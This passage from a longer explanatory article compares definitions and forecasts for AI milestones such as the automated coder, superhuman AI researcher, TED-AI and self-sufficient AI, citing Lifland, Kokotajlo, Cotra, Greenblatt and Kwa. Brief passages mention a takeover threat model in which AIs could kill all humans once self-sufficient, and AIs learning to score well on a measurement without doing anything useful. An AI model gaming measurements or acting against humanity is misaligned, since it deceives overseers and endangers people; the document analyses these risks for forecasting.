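Halstead's first forecast, made in August 2026, was January 2029. Lifland's first and last dates are about the same, but the last is for the automated coder, which is easier to reach than the superhuman coder. If the superhuman coder comes about a year after the automated coder, his August 2026 forecast puts it around the start of 2031, later than he expected in April 2025. By the same reasoning, Kokotajlo's forecast for the superhuman coder would be late 2028, about the same as before. The one-year gap comes from a model run with a fairly late date, so both adjustments may be too large.

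The main milestone changed again in November 2026, when Lifland and colleagues focused on the superhuman AI researcher. They similarly describe it as the point at which a company would rather rely solely on AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

### Can anyone tell when it has happened?

In the discussion under the April 2026 post on the AI Futures Project's blog, one reader objected to the lay-off test, pointing out that no company faces the choice. If Kokotajlo and Lifland disagreed about whether a company had reached the milestone, they couldn't settle it by imagining what would happen after each decision, since the company would presumably fall behind and go out of business either way. Only a company well past the milestone could lay off its engineers without serious harm.

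In the toy example, a company at exact parity loses 97% of its coding output whichever option it chooses. Companies that lay off all their engineers because they no longer need them will have passed the milestone some time before, perhaps by a wide margin.

The same reader objected that the change would be gradual. Laying off all the engineers might at first be catastrophic for a company, later a big but survivable setback, and finally something it had already done because their work wasn't worth the money. The reader wrote that unless a company moves through these stages quickly, it's unclear which point the milestone refers to.

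The parity test answers this on paper by setting the milestone at the point where losing the engineers would do exactly as much harm as losing the AI. In the toy example, that point is well inside the catastrophic part of the range. But the reader is right that the lay-off wording doesn't make this clear, and a precise definition doesn't help much if nobody can observe whether a company meets it.

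One of the authors acknowledged these weaknesses, asked whether the reader had a better idea, and said the alternatives they had considered all seemed worse. That reply is fair for defining a point in a model, where the computer calculates the output of AIs alone, but less satisfying for telling from the outside whether a company has reached the milestone.

Even Kokotajlo and Lifland, who did most to define the milestone, seem to disagree about what an AI needs to qualify as an automated coder. In the same discussion, Lifland attributed part of the difference between their forecasts to Kokotajlo's view that a less reliable AI would be enough. They also count the length of a task differently when many people work on it in parallel. Kokotajlo has also argued that an AI might only need to handle tasks long enough to reach "escape velocity", after which its abilities would grow faster than the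 tasks it faced. Lifland said he didn't fully understand that argument. Given these differences, outsiders will probably disagree about whether a given AI qualifies.

A company could test parity directly on one substantial project by giving it to a team of engineers without AI and to AIs without engineers, then comparing the results after a few weeks. But the project might not include the tasks that AIs do worst, such as keeping a large system working for years. With an exponent of −2, this omission could make the AIs look many times better than they are. In the toy example, if the trial included none of the weak 10% of tasks, the AIs would appear to be worth 100 human staffs instead of one.

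Another reader called layoffs "a terrible metric because of all the labor laws" and suggested looking at spending instead. The reader argued that once a company's spending on AI approaches what it pays its software engineers, we know it values AI coders as much as human ones.

The milestone concerns what a company would prefer, not whom it has dismissed, so the complaint about labour law is partly a misunderstanding. But it is a good reason not to wait for layoffs as a sign that the milestone has been reached. Notice periods, severance pay and a company's reputation as an employer could all keep engineers in their jobs long after the AI could replace them. They could also have new work by then, such as directing the AIs.

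Spending is a useful measure because a company can read it off its accounts, and because it rises gradually, so nobody has to agree on a single date. As a test for an automated coder, though, it could be wrong in either direction. In the version of the toy example where AIs produce nothing alone, they still raise the company's output 30-fold, so the company might well spend more on them than on its engineers, even though it would still need humans for every weak task. An automated coder could also be so cheap to run that its cost stayed far below the payroll. Leading AI companies also run their own models on chips they already rent or own, so their spending on AI coding depends on how they value the experiments those chips could have run instead.

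## Which milestones come after coding is automated?

Even when AI does all of a company's coding, people still decide what to code. The AI Futures Project tracks four milestones after that point. Three come from AI 2027: the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) and artificial superintelligence (ASI). The AI Futures Model adds top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which matches or beats the leading human experts in almost every kind of mental work.

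### The superhuman AI researcher

Kokotajlo and Lifland listed some tasks that might teach a superhuman coder to be a researcher. It could manage a team of AI coders that replicates a paper, or predict the result of an experiment. It could also name the most promising breakthroughs of the past six months, using only what people knew before then. They gave a 55% chance that the first superhuman coder would lack the necessary skills because its training hadn't covered them. They gave a 30% chance that closing the gap would take a scientific advance, such as a way to learn from much less data.

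The AI Futures Project has described the superhuman AI researcher in three ways:

| | April 2025 | December 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human yardstick | The company's best researcher | For research taste, a staff who are all as skilled as the company's top researcher; for coding, the ordinary coders | A team of the world's best researchers, without AI |
| Speed and copies | 30 times as fast, with 30 agents per human researcher | No separate requirement | No separate requirement |
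| Compute | 5% of the company's | 1% for research taste, 5% for coding | No limit in the wording |

The December 2025 version requires the AI to be an automated coder and to choose and interpret experiments as well as the imaginary staff of top researchers would. The AI gets less compute for the experiment work because, as the AI Futures Project explains, companies currently spend more labour on coding than on choosing experiments. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues redefined the milestone as a choice between AI and the world's best researchers, similar to the lay-off test for the automated coder.

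The April 2025 version is much harder to meet than the December one. It requires an AI that could use a fifth of the compute to supply six agents per human researcher, each working 30 times as fast as the best human researcher. An AI that only matched the best researchers at human speed, with one copy per human researcher, could meet the December version but would nominally have to do 900 times as much work to meet the April one.

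Dropping the factors of 30 also loosened the milestone's coding requirement. In AI 2027, a superhuman AI researcher also had to be a superhuman coder. Since December 2025, it has only had to be an automated coder, so an AI could replace every researcher at a company and still code too slowly to count as a superhuman coder.

The November 2026 version is harder to rank against the December one. The world's best researchers would presumably write better code than a company's ordinary coders, which makes the November milestone harder to reach. But the thousand best people would on average have worse taste than a thousand copies of the very best one, which could make it easier. The lack of a compute limit could also make it easier, since a company might prefer the AIs even if they needed a quarter of its chips.

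The AI Futures Project says that a superhuman AI researcher makes all human researchers obsolete. This follows from its model, which treats research taste as a single number. In the model, AIs replace any researchers whose taste is worse than theirs, so once they match the top researcher, no human can improve the company's choices. But taste is probably several skills. An AI might be excellent at spotting flawed experiments but bad at telling which line of research will still matter in two years. It could then equal a team of top researchers overall and still do much better with their help, just as an automated coder can still need engineers. The model leaves out these gains from combining human and AI judgement.

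### The superintelligent AI researcher

A superintelligent AI researcher outperforms the company's top researcher by twice as much as the top researcher outperforms the median one. It has the same compute limits as the superhuman AI researcher and must also be an automated coder.

To measure these gaps, the AI Futures Project uses standard deviations. Imagine drawing endless researchers from the process that produced the company's real ones, for example by visiting the same company on parallel Earths. If the AI is better than a fraction $p$ of them, its score is

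$$s = \Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. The median researcher scores 0, and someone better than 97.7% of researchers scores 2. An AI reaches the milestone when

$$s_{\text{SIAR}} - s_{\text{top}} = 2\,(s_{\text{top}} - s_{\text{median}}).$$

If the top researcher is at the 99.9th percentile, roughly where one would expect the best of 1,000 people to be, they score 3.1 above the median researcher. The milestone is twice that gap, or 6.2, above the top researcher, and therefore 9.3 above the median one.

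The bar depends on the company's size. If the top researcher were the best of 100, at the 99th percentile, the scores would be about 2.3 and 7.0. The same AI could therefore count as a superintelligent AI researcher at a small company but not at a large one.

To turn scores into research progress, the AI Futures Model assumes that each standard deviation multiplies the value of a researcher's experiments by the same factor. By default, a researcher at 3.1 chooses experiments 3.7 times as valuable as the median researcher's. At 9.3, an AI's experiments would be $3.7^3$, or about 51, times as valuable as the median researcher's and 14 times as valuable as the top researcher's. (The model actually gives somewhat less, because it also assumes that taste has an upper limit.)

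In April 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland defined the gap by the value of a researcher's work. They described it in two ways, which they treated as equivalent. In the first, the ratio between the AI and the top researcher is two doublings (four times) larger than the ratio between the top researcher and the median one. In the second, the AI's lead is twice as large on a logarithmic scale. The two descriptions agree only if the top researcher is 4 times as good as the median. If the top researcher were 10 times as good, the AI would have to be 40 times as good as the top researcher under the first description and 100 times under the second. At the later model's ratio of 3.7, the difference is small (about 15 and 14 times).

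### What can 9.3 standard deviations mean?

Only about one researcher in $10^{20}$ would score 9.3. If each parallel Earth had 1,000 researchers, finding one who scored that high would mean searching about $10^{17}$ Earths.

There may be no such person on any of them. Human brains are limited in size and speed, and people have only a few decades to learn. An AI better than any researcher a human brain could produce would beat 100% of the imaginary draws, so its score would be infinite. Taken literally, the definition could give the same score to an AI slightly beyond the human limit and one far beyond it.

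The 9.3 figure is therefore an extrapolation. The model extends the relationship between rank and research value among humans three times as far. The evidence is thin even within the human range. The forecasters surveyed 12 people, whose answers implied that a standard deviation is worth about as much near the top as it is on average between the median and the top. That supports the model's assumption for human researchers, but it is not evidence about what happens at three times the distance.

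The research itself also limits how much better an AI can get at choosing experiments. If the best possible experiments are 20 times as valuable as those a median researcher picks, no AI can pick ones 51 times as valuable. The room for improvement over the best humans probably differs between problems.

For these reasons, the factor of 14 seems easier to interpret than the 9.3. It means the AI would make about as much progress from one experiment as the top researcher makes from 14, which a company could at least try to measure.

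### Top-expert-dominating AI

Ryan Greenblatt proposed the term TED-AI in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D*, to mark the point when human cognitive labour becomes obsolete. A TED-AI outdoes top human experts at virtually all tasks that people can do remotely, works at least twice as fast and costs at most five times as much. The experts may use only AI that was available by January 2023. Otherwise an expert could hand the whole task to the new AI, and the test would compare the AI with itself.

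Greenblatt's definition allows the AI to cost more than a human. He originally required it to cost half as much, but he realized that once AI outdid the experts, wages would fall and compute would get more expensive until employers had little preference between AI and humans. A commenter objected that human labour isn't obsolete if people are still five times cheaper at some tasks. The commenter also argued that AI's abilities will be uneven, so by the time it costs only five times as much as a human on its worst task, it will be far better than humans at most others.

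The AI Futures Project uses a different test. An AI arrives in the present-day United States with the resources of a large tech company and three months to prepare. It must then be able to fully automate 95% of remote jobs. It must be able to do any 10% of them at the same time on half of the country's AI compute, but it doesn't have to do them all at once, since there may not be enough chips. If there were 40 million remote jobs, for example, it would have to be able to do 38 million of them, and about 4 million at the same time.

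The three months of preparation matter because many jobs depend on knowledge that people pick up only at work. Another comment on Greenblatt's post gave the example of engineers deep in the AI chip supply chain, who know their own operation in great detail. An AI might be able to replace them after learning from them for a month, but not on its first day. If the definition required it to replace them immediately, TED-AI might arrive long after AI had surpassed people at everything important. Greenblatt agreed that his definition had left this unclear, and said he now sets aside experience very specific to one job.

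The jobs test is easier to meet than the short definition in one way, because an AI can take over a typical accountant's job without being as good as the best accountant. The jobs that do need a top expert could mostly fall within the exempt 5%.

It is also harder because automating a job fully means doing every task in it. Suppose each job consists of 20 tasks, and an AI can do 99% of all tasks, with the gaps spread at random. It could fully automate only 82% of jobs. To reach 95% of jobs, it would have to do 99.7% of tasks. AI's weaknesses probably cluster in certain jobs, which would make the milestone less demanding, but a few common weaknesses could still delay it a lot.

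Lifland and colleagues have since described TED-AI as AI that can automate all white-collar work. This description goes beyond the December 2025 test because it has no 5% exemption and includes work that isn't remote, such as a barrister's work in court.

### Artificial superintelligence

The test for artificial superintelligence covers the same 95% of remote jobs and allows the same preparation, but the AI must outperform the best human by twice the gap between the best human and the median professional.

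To define the median professional, the AI Futures Project imagines that everyone who took the SAT, the American college entrance exam, had trained for the job, and uses the median of that group. It doesn't use the median of the actual profession because in a small and highly selective field, that person may be nearly as good as the best, and such a small gap would make the milestone easy to reach.

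The best human in such a large group is further above the median. If the best human is one in a million, about 4.75 standard deviations above the median, then artificial superintelligence is about 14.3 standard deviations above it. All the doubts about the 9.3 figure are stronger here, and they apply to nearly every kind of remote job.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's April 2025 version required this superiority at every cognitive task, so an AI that was very bad at one obscure task would not have qualified. The December 2025 version allows an AI to fail at 5% of jobs.

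### Which milestones are stronger?

Using the December 2025 definitions, some of the milestones form a clear order and others don't:

| If an AI is | must it also be | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A superhuman AI researcher | An automated coder? | Yes, by definition |
| A superintelligent AI researcher | A superhuman AI researcher? | Yes, because it has better taste on the same compute |
| Artificial superintelligence | TED-AI? | Yes, if TED-AI's compute limit applies to both |
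| TED-AI | A superhuman AI researcher? | Probably, but not by definition |
| A superintelligent AI researcher | TED-AI? | No |
| TED-AI | A superintelligent AI researcher? | No |

Greenblatt thinks the superhuman AI researcher is probably a lower bar than TED-AI, because an AI that outdoes experts at virtually everything could also do AI research, "if we put aside cost constraints." But both definitions limit compute. TED-AI may use half of the country's AI compute to do a tenth of the country's remote jobs, while the superhuman AI researcher gets 1% of one company's compute for research taste. An AI could therefore qualify as TED-AI but need too much compute to qualify as a superhuman AI researcher. AI research could also be among the 5% of jobs that the TED-AI definition exempts, though it would be strange for an AI to master almost every other remote job and not that one.

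Either the superintelligent AI researcher or TED-AI could come first, because the former requires an AI to be far better than the best humans at AI research, while the latter requires it to match top experts in every field. An AI could choose experiments 14 times as well as the best human but be too bad at interpreting images to replace architects or film editors. Another could match the top experts in every field, including AI research, without being far ahead of them in any.

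How often an AI would be a superhuman AI researcher without also being TED-AI depends on what AI research involves. If research takes little more than coding and good judgement about experiments, an AI could do it superbly and still be useless at most jobs. If researchers also need to write well, negotiate for resources and work out what customers want, an AI that replaced them would already have many of the skills other office workers use. One view among forecasters is that a superhuman AI researcher would have to beat humans at basically everything except vision, so it would already be close to TED-AI.

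Milestones that are far apart in ability could still arrive close together. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that a company with a superhuman AI researcher could use it to build better AIs and would quickly reach TED-AI. He calls both "superintelligence", so a reader who takes his estimates as forecasts of artificial superintelligence in the AI Futures Project's sense would think he is predicting far more capable AI than he is.

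### From research skill to general skill

The AI Futures Model simulates only coding and research taste, so it uses research taste to place TED-AI on its timeline. The forecaster guesses how far above the top human an AI's research taste will be when AI in general reaches the level of top experts, measured in multiples of the gap between the median and top researcher.

The superintelligent AI researcher is defined as two units above the top human, so the forecaster's guess for TED-AI determines which milestone comes first. Suppose the top researcher scores 3.1 and each unit is also 3.1. If the forecaster guesses one unit, TED-AI arrives when research taste reaches 6.2, before the superintelligent AI researcher at 9.3. If the guess is three units, TED-AI arrives at 12.4, after the superintelligent AI researcher. The order in a given simulation therefore isn't evidence about which will come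 first in reality. The AI Futures Project calls the conversion very rough.

One reason for doubt is that different skills may improve at very different rates, even within research. In *AI Takeoff*, the LessWrong writer ronbodkin (2026) splits research taste into two skills. "Transfer" is skill at finding small experiments whose gains carry over to large models. A company can check whether the gains carry over by training the large model, so transfer is fairly easy to teach an AI. "Validity" is skill at choosing goals and measurements that reflect what people want from a model. It is harder to teach because an AI can learn to score well on a measurement without doing anything useful.

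In the AI Futures Model, research taste improves by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. When ronbodkin applied this rate to both parts of taste, his model predicted TED-AI in June 2027. When he slowed validity to 0.5 a year, the prediction moved to February 2029. The result shows that treating taste as one skill can move the date by 20 months, but it doesn't show that 2029 is more likely, because the 0.5 is an assumption.

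A lack of data may also slow progress in fields other than AI research. ronbodkin cites Tom Reed's argument that most of the data for superintelligence outside coding will become available only after companies use AI throughout the economy. If so, even an AI that is brilliant at AI research would have to wait for that data, and TED-AI could arrive well after such an AI does. The counterargument is that better AI research would find ways to learn from less data, but nobody yet knows how little would be enough.

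### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

AI companies describe milestones too, usually less precisely. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described such AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter." He said it would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, work alone for days or weeks on anything a person can do at a computer, and run as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

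Greenblatt tried to make this precise enough to check in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* He inferred that powerful AI should be able to do three things:

- Automate AI research fully or almost fully, with progress at least about as fast as human researchers would achieve.
- Automate almost all the remote scientific work at any one company or laboratory, in most fields.
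- Automate the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs, with enough copies to do perhaps more than 25% of that work in the US at once.

Greenblatt's requirement for AI research is weaker than the superhuman AI researcher milestone, since the AI only has to match ordinary human progress, not that of a staff of top researchers. Amodei's own description is much stronger than Greenblatt's requirement. It requires more skill than the most capable humans have, and its range of speeds includes the 30x speed in the April 2025 definition.

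Powerful AI is closer to TED-AI in breadth, but neither implies the other. Greenblatt's version has to do more than 25% of remote white-collar work at once, compared with 10% of remote jobs for TED-AI. But its "vast majority" of jobs could mean 80%, too few for TED-AI. Powerful AI also doesn't have to be artificial superintelligence, because it can be better than the best humans without leading them by twice as much as they lead the median professional.

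In autumn 2025, Greenblatt gave powerful AI about a 6% chance of arriving by early 2027. He also sketched a timeline on which Anthropic's prediction could come true. In it, AI fully automates AI research in February 2027, and powerful AI, a broader milestone, follows in March. The gap is only about a month because AI research would by then be going so fast that AI could quickly catch up in the remaining fields.

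He proposed treating the prediction as clearly false if AI obviously lacked these abilities at the start of July 2027. He expected the automation of AI research to be the easiest to judge, at least for people who work at AI companies. The others could take longer to judge, because establishing whether AI can do most jobs across an economy is messier, and outsiders can't test a model that a company hasn't released.

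## How else can the automation of AI research be defined?

The AI Futures Project's milestones compare AI with a particular human staff. Other forecasters define automation by how much output a company would lose if its people left, or by the share of research tasks that AI can do. A company could be almost fully automated by the second definition and not at all by the first, if its AI could do 99% of the research tasks but achieve nothing without people.

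### What happens if the people leave?

A removal test measures how much output would fall if the humans, or the AIs, disappeared. *Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) illustrates this with farming. Crop yields would probably fall by well over 90% without modern machinery, and by 100% without people, because the machines would sit idle. The two losses add up to more than 100% because people and machines make each other more productive.

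Cotra defines three milestones, which can apply to any sector of the economy:

- **Adequacy:** AIs can produce something without humans, however slowly.
- **Parity:** Losing the AIs would reduce output more than losing the humans.
- **Supremacy:** Losing the humans would increase output.

AI has reached supremacy in chess. A person can still draw against a chess program by playing every move another program suggests, but the person contributes nothing. Anyone trying to win the most games per dollar would use the program alone.

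Let $Y_A$ be what the AIs produce alone, $Y_H$ what the humans produce alone, and $Y_{HA}$ what they produce together. Adequacy means $Y_A > 0$, parity means $Y_A > Y_H$, and supremacy means $Y_A > Y_{HA}$.

Cotra's earlier test for the full automation of AI research was whether a company could fire all its technical staff and slow down by less than 25%, or $Y_A > 0.75\,Y_{HA}$. Early in 2026 she gave this about a 10% chance of happening by the end of the year. She describes the test as somewhat more demanding than parity, and it is less demanding than supremacy because the company can still lose up to a quarter of its speed. In theory an AI could pass it without reaching parity, if humans and AIs were so interchangeable that losing either would barely slow research. That becomes impossible once AI has sped up research by more than a third, since losing the AIs would then slow it by more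 than 25%.

The toy example from the discussion of the automated coder shows how far apart these points can be. The AIs produce 100 times as much as the human staff on 90% of the tasks but are weak at the other 10%, so the company moves all its people to those. The table varies how good the AIs are at the weak tasks, where the human staff would produce 1 unit by themselves if they had to cover every task:

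| AI output on the weak tasks | Output lost without humans | Output lost without AIs | Test the AIs have just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 97% | None |
| 0.01 | 99.9% | 97% | Adequacy |
| 0.316 | 97% | 97% | Parity |
| 19 | 25% | 99% | Cotra's 25% test |
| 50 | 5% | 99% | A stricter 5% test |

The top row resembles farming. To get from parity to passing the 25% test, the AIs have to become about 60 times as productive at the tasks they do worst, a large increase for a test described as "somewhat" more demanding.

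In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt gave a 30% chance that AI research would reach parity by the end of 2028. He gave 26% for full automation, by which he means that firing all the humans would slow research by only about 5%. The small difference suggests that he expects AI to get from parity to full automation fairly fast.

Supremacy isn't in the table because extra people can never reduce output in this formula. Including it would require counting the resources people use, such as their salaries and the time AIs spend explaining things to them. If the AIs produced 100 units on every task, people would add only about 1% to output, so the company would do better without them once working with them used more than 1% of its resources.

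Greenblatt also defined parity more precisely. He compares firing the humans with going back to the AI of 2020, because a company that studies AI would have nothing to study without any. For AI research, "humans" means everyone at the company who can program or has done machine-learning research, so a company can't pass the test by replacing its researchers with its other programmers.

### Why adequacy could pass unnoticed

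In April 2026, Cotra thought that AI research had probably not reached adequacy. She expected that AI agents would get catastrophically stuck if they replaced all the humans. But she wasn't sure, because agents could already work for a long time, start other agents and leave each other notes. Tens of thousands of them might write a lot of terrible code and still, over years, advance AI research a little.

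No company would run that experiment, because the first AIs barely able to do research alone would be far less productive without people than with them. The change wouldn't show up in the company's ordinary results either. In the toy example, the combined output of humans and AIs rises by only about 0.1% between the first row and the second.

The definition also doesn't say how long the AIs have to keep making progress. Suppose a group of agents improves a model for three weeks and then can't improve it any further. The agents would count as adequate in a two-week trial but probably not in a one-year trial.

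### Six milestones and their dates

Cotra applies the three tests to AI research and to AI production, which covers everything needed to make and run AI systems, including chip factories, the machines inside them and power plants. She expects these two domains to set the pace for all the others. In April 2026 her expectations were roughly these:

| | AI research | AI production |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | By about 2028, and possibly already reached | After AI research supremacy |
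| Parity | Early 2030 | Mid 2032 |
| Supremacy | Within a year of research parity | After mid 2032 |

Greenblatt gives the parity dates as her medians. His own medians were early 2031 for research parity and late 2034 for a broader version of production parity that also includes everything needed to win a war.

Her reasoning starts from research parity, when AI companies would in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands. She wrote in Planned Obsolescence that this would massively speed up progress and lead to research supremacy within another year. The resulting AIs could probably learn new skills from far less data, including how to control robots, mine ore and make chips. After that, automating production would mostly require building enough robots and other machines for the AIs to operate.

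The production dates therefore depend heavily on the research dates. If AIs that excelled at research still needed huge amounts of data to learn physical work, production could lag research by much more than two years.

Cotra would probably now give earlier dates than the April ones. In November, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Cotra (2026) then wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the finding naively pointed to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected.

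### Self-sufficient AI

In January 2026, Cotra proposed a test in Planned Obsolescence based on removing all humans. A population of AIs is self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. The population includes the chips, robots, factories and power plants it runs on. The AIs would have to repair all of this to survive, and to grow they would eventually have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips and build new power sources.

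She proposed the milestone partly because people interpret phrases like "virtually all cognitive tasks" very differently, while a world where the machines keep running after everyone has died is easy to picture. The milestone is also relevant to the risk of human extinction, since AIs that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would also destroy themselves.

Self-sufficiency depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do. If human workers still maintained the power plants, AIs capable of doing the job might not have the robots to take over in time. Cotra doubted this would delay the milestone by more than a couple of years, because AI companies and their suppliers would race to automate. She thought self-sufficient AI might arrive within five years and probably would within ten.

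Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, thinks it will take far longer. In Cotra and Lee's debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he gave it less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years. His median was 50 years, and he saw a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee's main reason is that physical technology spreads slowly even when it works. Six years earlier, he wrote about Starship, whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches, and thought the robots would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Humanoid robots also have much worse hands than people and wear out much sooner. Lee expects 10 to 20 years to pass between the first prototype as capable as a human body and the point when there are 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired copies.

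Cotra replied that companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, and that these are probably held back more by their "brains" than by their bodies. If better AI made them useful, production might already be growing fast. If companies build 10,000 this year, double production every year, and no robot ever breaks, they will have a million after about seven years and 100 million after a little over 13. Ten years could therefore be enough if the AIs need a few million bodies, but not if they need 100 million. Durability matters just as much, because if each robot lasted only a week, making 100 million a year would keep only about 2 million working at a time.

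They also disagreed about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee said that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra expects companies to train AIs on much of this knowledge because it would be profitable, and AIs to work out the rest by trial and error. She also thinks very intelligent AIs might skip humanoid robots and develop tiny self-replicating machines based on biology. Lee wouldn't rule that out but thought it might take decades.

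Lee's 50-year estimate is little evidence about when AI will reach research parity, because research parity doesn't require robots. Someone could accept all his doubts about robots and still expect AI to take over AI research within a few years. Lee agreed that AI could make all of a society's high-level decisions a decade or more before robots could replace people, if humans with cameras and earpieces followed its instructions. He thought this would take tens of millions of humans, while Cotra had suggested a thousand.

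### The share of tasks

Tom Davidson measured takeoff by the share of tasks that AI could do. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he starts the clock when AI could easily take over 20% of cognitive tasks and stops it when AI could take over all of them. He gave these probabilities, assuming that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2100:

| Time from 20% to 100% | Probability |
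|---|---|
| Under 3 months | About 10% |
| Under 1 year | About 25% |
| Under 3 years | About 50% |
| Under 10 years | About 80% |

Davidson called the numbers "very much in flux". They cover cognitive tasks across the world economy, not just in AI research. He expected AI to automate AI research sooner than the rest of the economy, which is one reason he thought takeoff could be fast. AI might already be doing much of AI research when it could do only a fifth of the economy's cognitive tasks.

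Kwa's simple model, in the METR note of February 2026, applies the same kind of measure to AI research alone. It reduces the AI Futures Model from 33 parameters to 8, and Kwa built it and wrote it up in about 15 hours. He left out time horizons, which he considers too poorly defined to support a forecast.

The model calls the share of research tasks that AI has automated $f$. Kwa assumes that automated tasks never hold anything up and that people work only on the rest, so labour speeds up as in Amdahl's law, by a factor of

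$$\frac{1}{1-f}.$$

Research output also depends on compute:

$$R = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta},$$

where $L$ is the amount of human labour and $C$ is compute. Kwa's ranges put the exponent $\alpha$ between about 0.1 and 0.35. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and compute unchanged, the results are:

| Share automated | Speedup in labour | Speedup in research |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.15 |
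| 90% | 10 | 1.6 |
| 99% | 100 | 2.5 |

The last percentage points of automation matter most, since going from 90% to 99% multiplies labour by ten, while going from 0% to 50% only doubles it. But even 99% automation makes research only about 2.5 times as fast, because the labour speedup works like having more people rather than faster ones. Converting extra coders into faster ones at the AI Futures Model's rate, with Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, gives a similar figure of 3.5.

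Two more equations complete the loop. The efficiency of AI software, $S$, grows according to

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = R\,S^{1-\beta},$$

where $\beta$ measures how much harder improvements get as software gets better. If $\beta$ is 0.5 and software becomes 100 times as efficient, the next 10% improvement takes 10 times as much research. Better software and more compute then let AI automate more tasks:

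$$f = \sigma\big(v\,(\log (CS) - \log E)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $CS$ is effective compute, $E$ is the amount needed to automate half of all tasks, and $v$ is how quickly better AI leads to more automation.

The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that approaches 1 but never reaches it, so AI never automates 100% of the tasks. Kwa chose this partly to be conservative. He also finds it plausible that once AI does more than half the research, each further improvement will automate a constant fraction of what is left, which would always leave some work for humans.

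Getting from 90% to 99% takes about 900 times as much effective compute if $v$ is in the middle of Kwa's range. At the early 2026 pace he assumes, with software improving 5-fold a year and compute growing 2.6-fold, that would take about 2.7 years. The figure of 900 is very uncertain, since it could be anywhere from about 36 to 24,000 across his range for $v$.

Kwa describes his parameter values as educated guesses. He assumed that AI had automated between 25% and 50% of research by January 2026 and that $\beta$ was between 0.3 and 1. With these inputs, the model's median date for 99% automation was 2032. $v$ and $\beta$ affect the date most. Labour's share of research has little effect, because automation increases labour while companies keep adding compute, so research speeds up whether labour or compute contributes more.

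The 2032 date predates the evidence of faster progress that appeared later in 2026. Kwa assumes that better research taste gives no extra boost and that extra work on one task can't make up for too little on another. Both assumptions make the date later. Kwa also treats labour and compute as more substitutable than the AI Futures Model does, which makes the date earlier.

### Lifland's objections

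Eli Lifland welcomed a model based on uplift, but thought its forecast that AI would automate 99% of AI research before 2040 was implausibly confident. Kwa agreed that he was less certain than the model's forecast implied.

Kwa and Lifland disagreed more about whether estimates of uplift can narrow down the date. Kwa argued that they can. If AI was as useful at the start of 2026 as having 1.6 times as many engineers, a figure he took from the AI Futures Project's website, his formula gives 37.5% automation. If the share was at most 20% a year earlier, automation is rising steeply, which is evidence against very late dates. Lifland replied that there was too little evidence about current uplift or its trend to support much confidence.

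He also pointed out that the figure on the website was out of date and should have been 1.8. If automation started at 20% in January 2025 and keeps moving along Kwa's curve at a constant rate, raising the uplift for January 2026 from 1.6 to 1.8 brings 99% automation forward from late 2031 to early 2030. Nobody could measure uplift accurately enough at the time to distinguish 1.6 from 1.8, so Lifland's doubts seem justified. The steep rise is still some evidence against dates in the 2040s, as Kwa said. Both thought uplift could plausibly become the better basis for a forecast by the end of 2026.

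### Where shares and removal tests disagree

In Kwa's model, people always do some of the tasks, and nothing makes up for a task left undone. If the people left, $L$ would be zero and research would stop, whether AI had automated 50% of the tasks or 99.99%. AI could therefore make labour 100 times as productive without reaching Cotra's weakest milestone, adequacy. In farming, for example, if machines have made the work more than ten times as productive, Kwa's formula implies that they have automated over 90% of it, yet the harvest would still fail without farmers.

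The share of tasks automated also depends on how one counts tasks. If a researcher's 40-hour week consists of 90 ten-minute jobs and 10 jobs that take two and a half hours each, an AI that does all the short jobs has automated 90% of the tasks but only 37.5% of the working time. Kwa's formula gives a speedup of 10 with the first number and 1.6 with the second. The speedup of 1.6 is correct, because the researcher still has to do 25 of the original 40 hours of work.

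The hours also have to be those researchers worked before AI took over any of the work. Researchers now spend their time on whatever AI can't do, so a survey of their current hours would show almost nothing for AI to automate, however much it had already taken over.

Inferring the automated share from uplift is also unreliable. In November 2026, Cotra estimated very roughly that AI had made labour at Anthropic 10 times as productive, meaning that researchers did everything 10 times as fast. The AI Futures Model would treat that as equal to having 100 times as many people, at least for coders. Kwa's formula would then put the automated share at 99%, compared with 90% for 10 times as many people. At 99%, Anthropic would already have met the milestone that Kwa's model placed in 2032, but it probably hadn't. AI can speed up labour that much while doing a smaller share of the tasks if extra work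 on some tasks can partly make up for less on others.

Removal tests avoid these counting problems, but no company will fire all its researchers to run one. An outage of its AI tools could give a company a rough idea of what it would lose without AI, which is half of the parity comparison. A short outage would understate the loss, though, because people can spend a day without AI catching up on meetings. The 25% test has a similar timing problem, because experiments already under way would keep producing results for a while after the staff had gone.

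The share of research tasks that are automated is a more practical measure for tracking progress from month to month. Anthropic published a graph of how many of its research tasks were at each of several levels of automation, which avoids classifying each task as either automated or not. Lifland and colleagues extended the trend and projected a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027, without allowing for any further speedup from automation. But that milestone isn't defined by any particular share. Whether AI can do research alone could depend on the last few tasks, and a trend based on easier tasks is probably least reliable for those.

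### The automated coder and the superhuman AI researcher as removal tests

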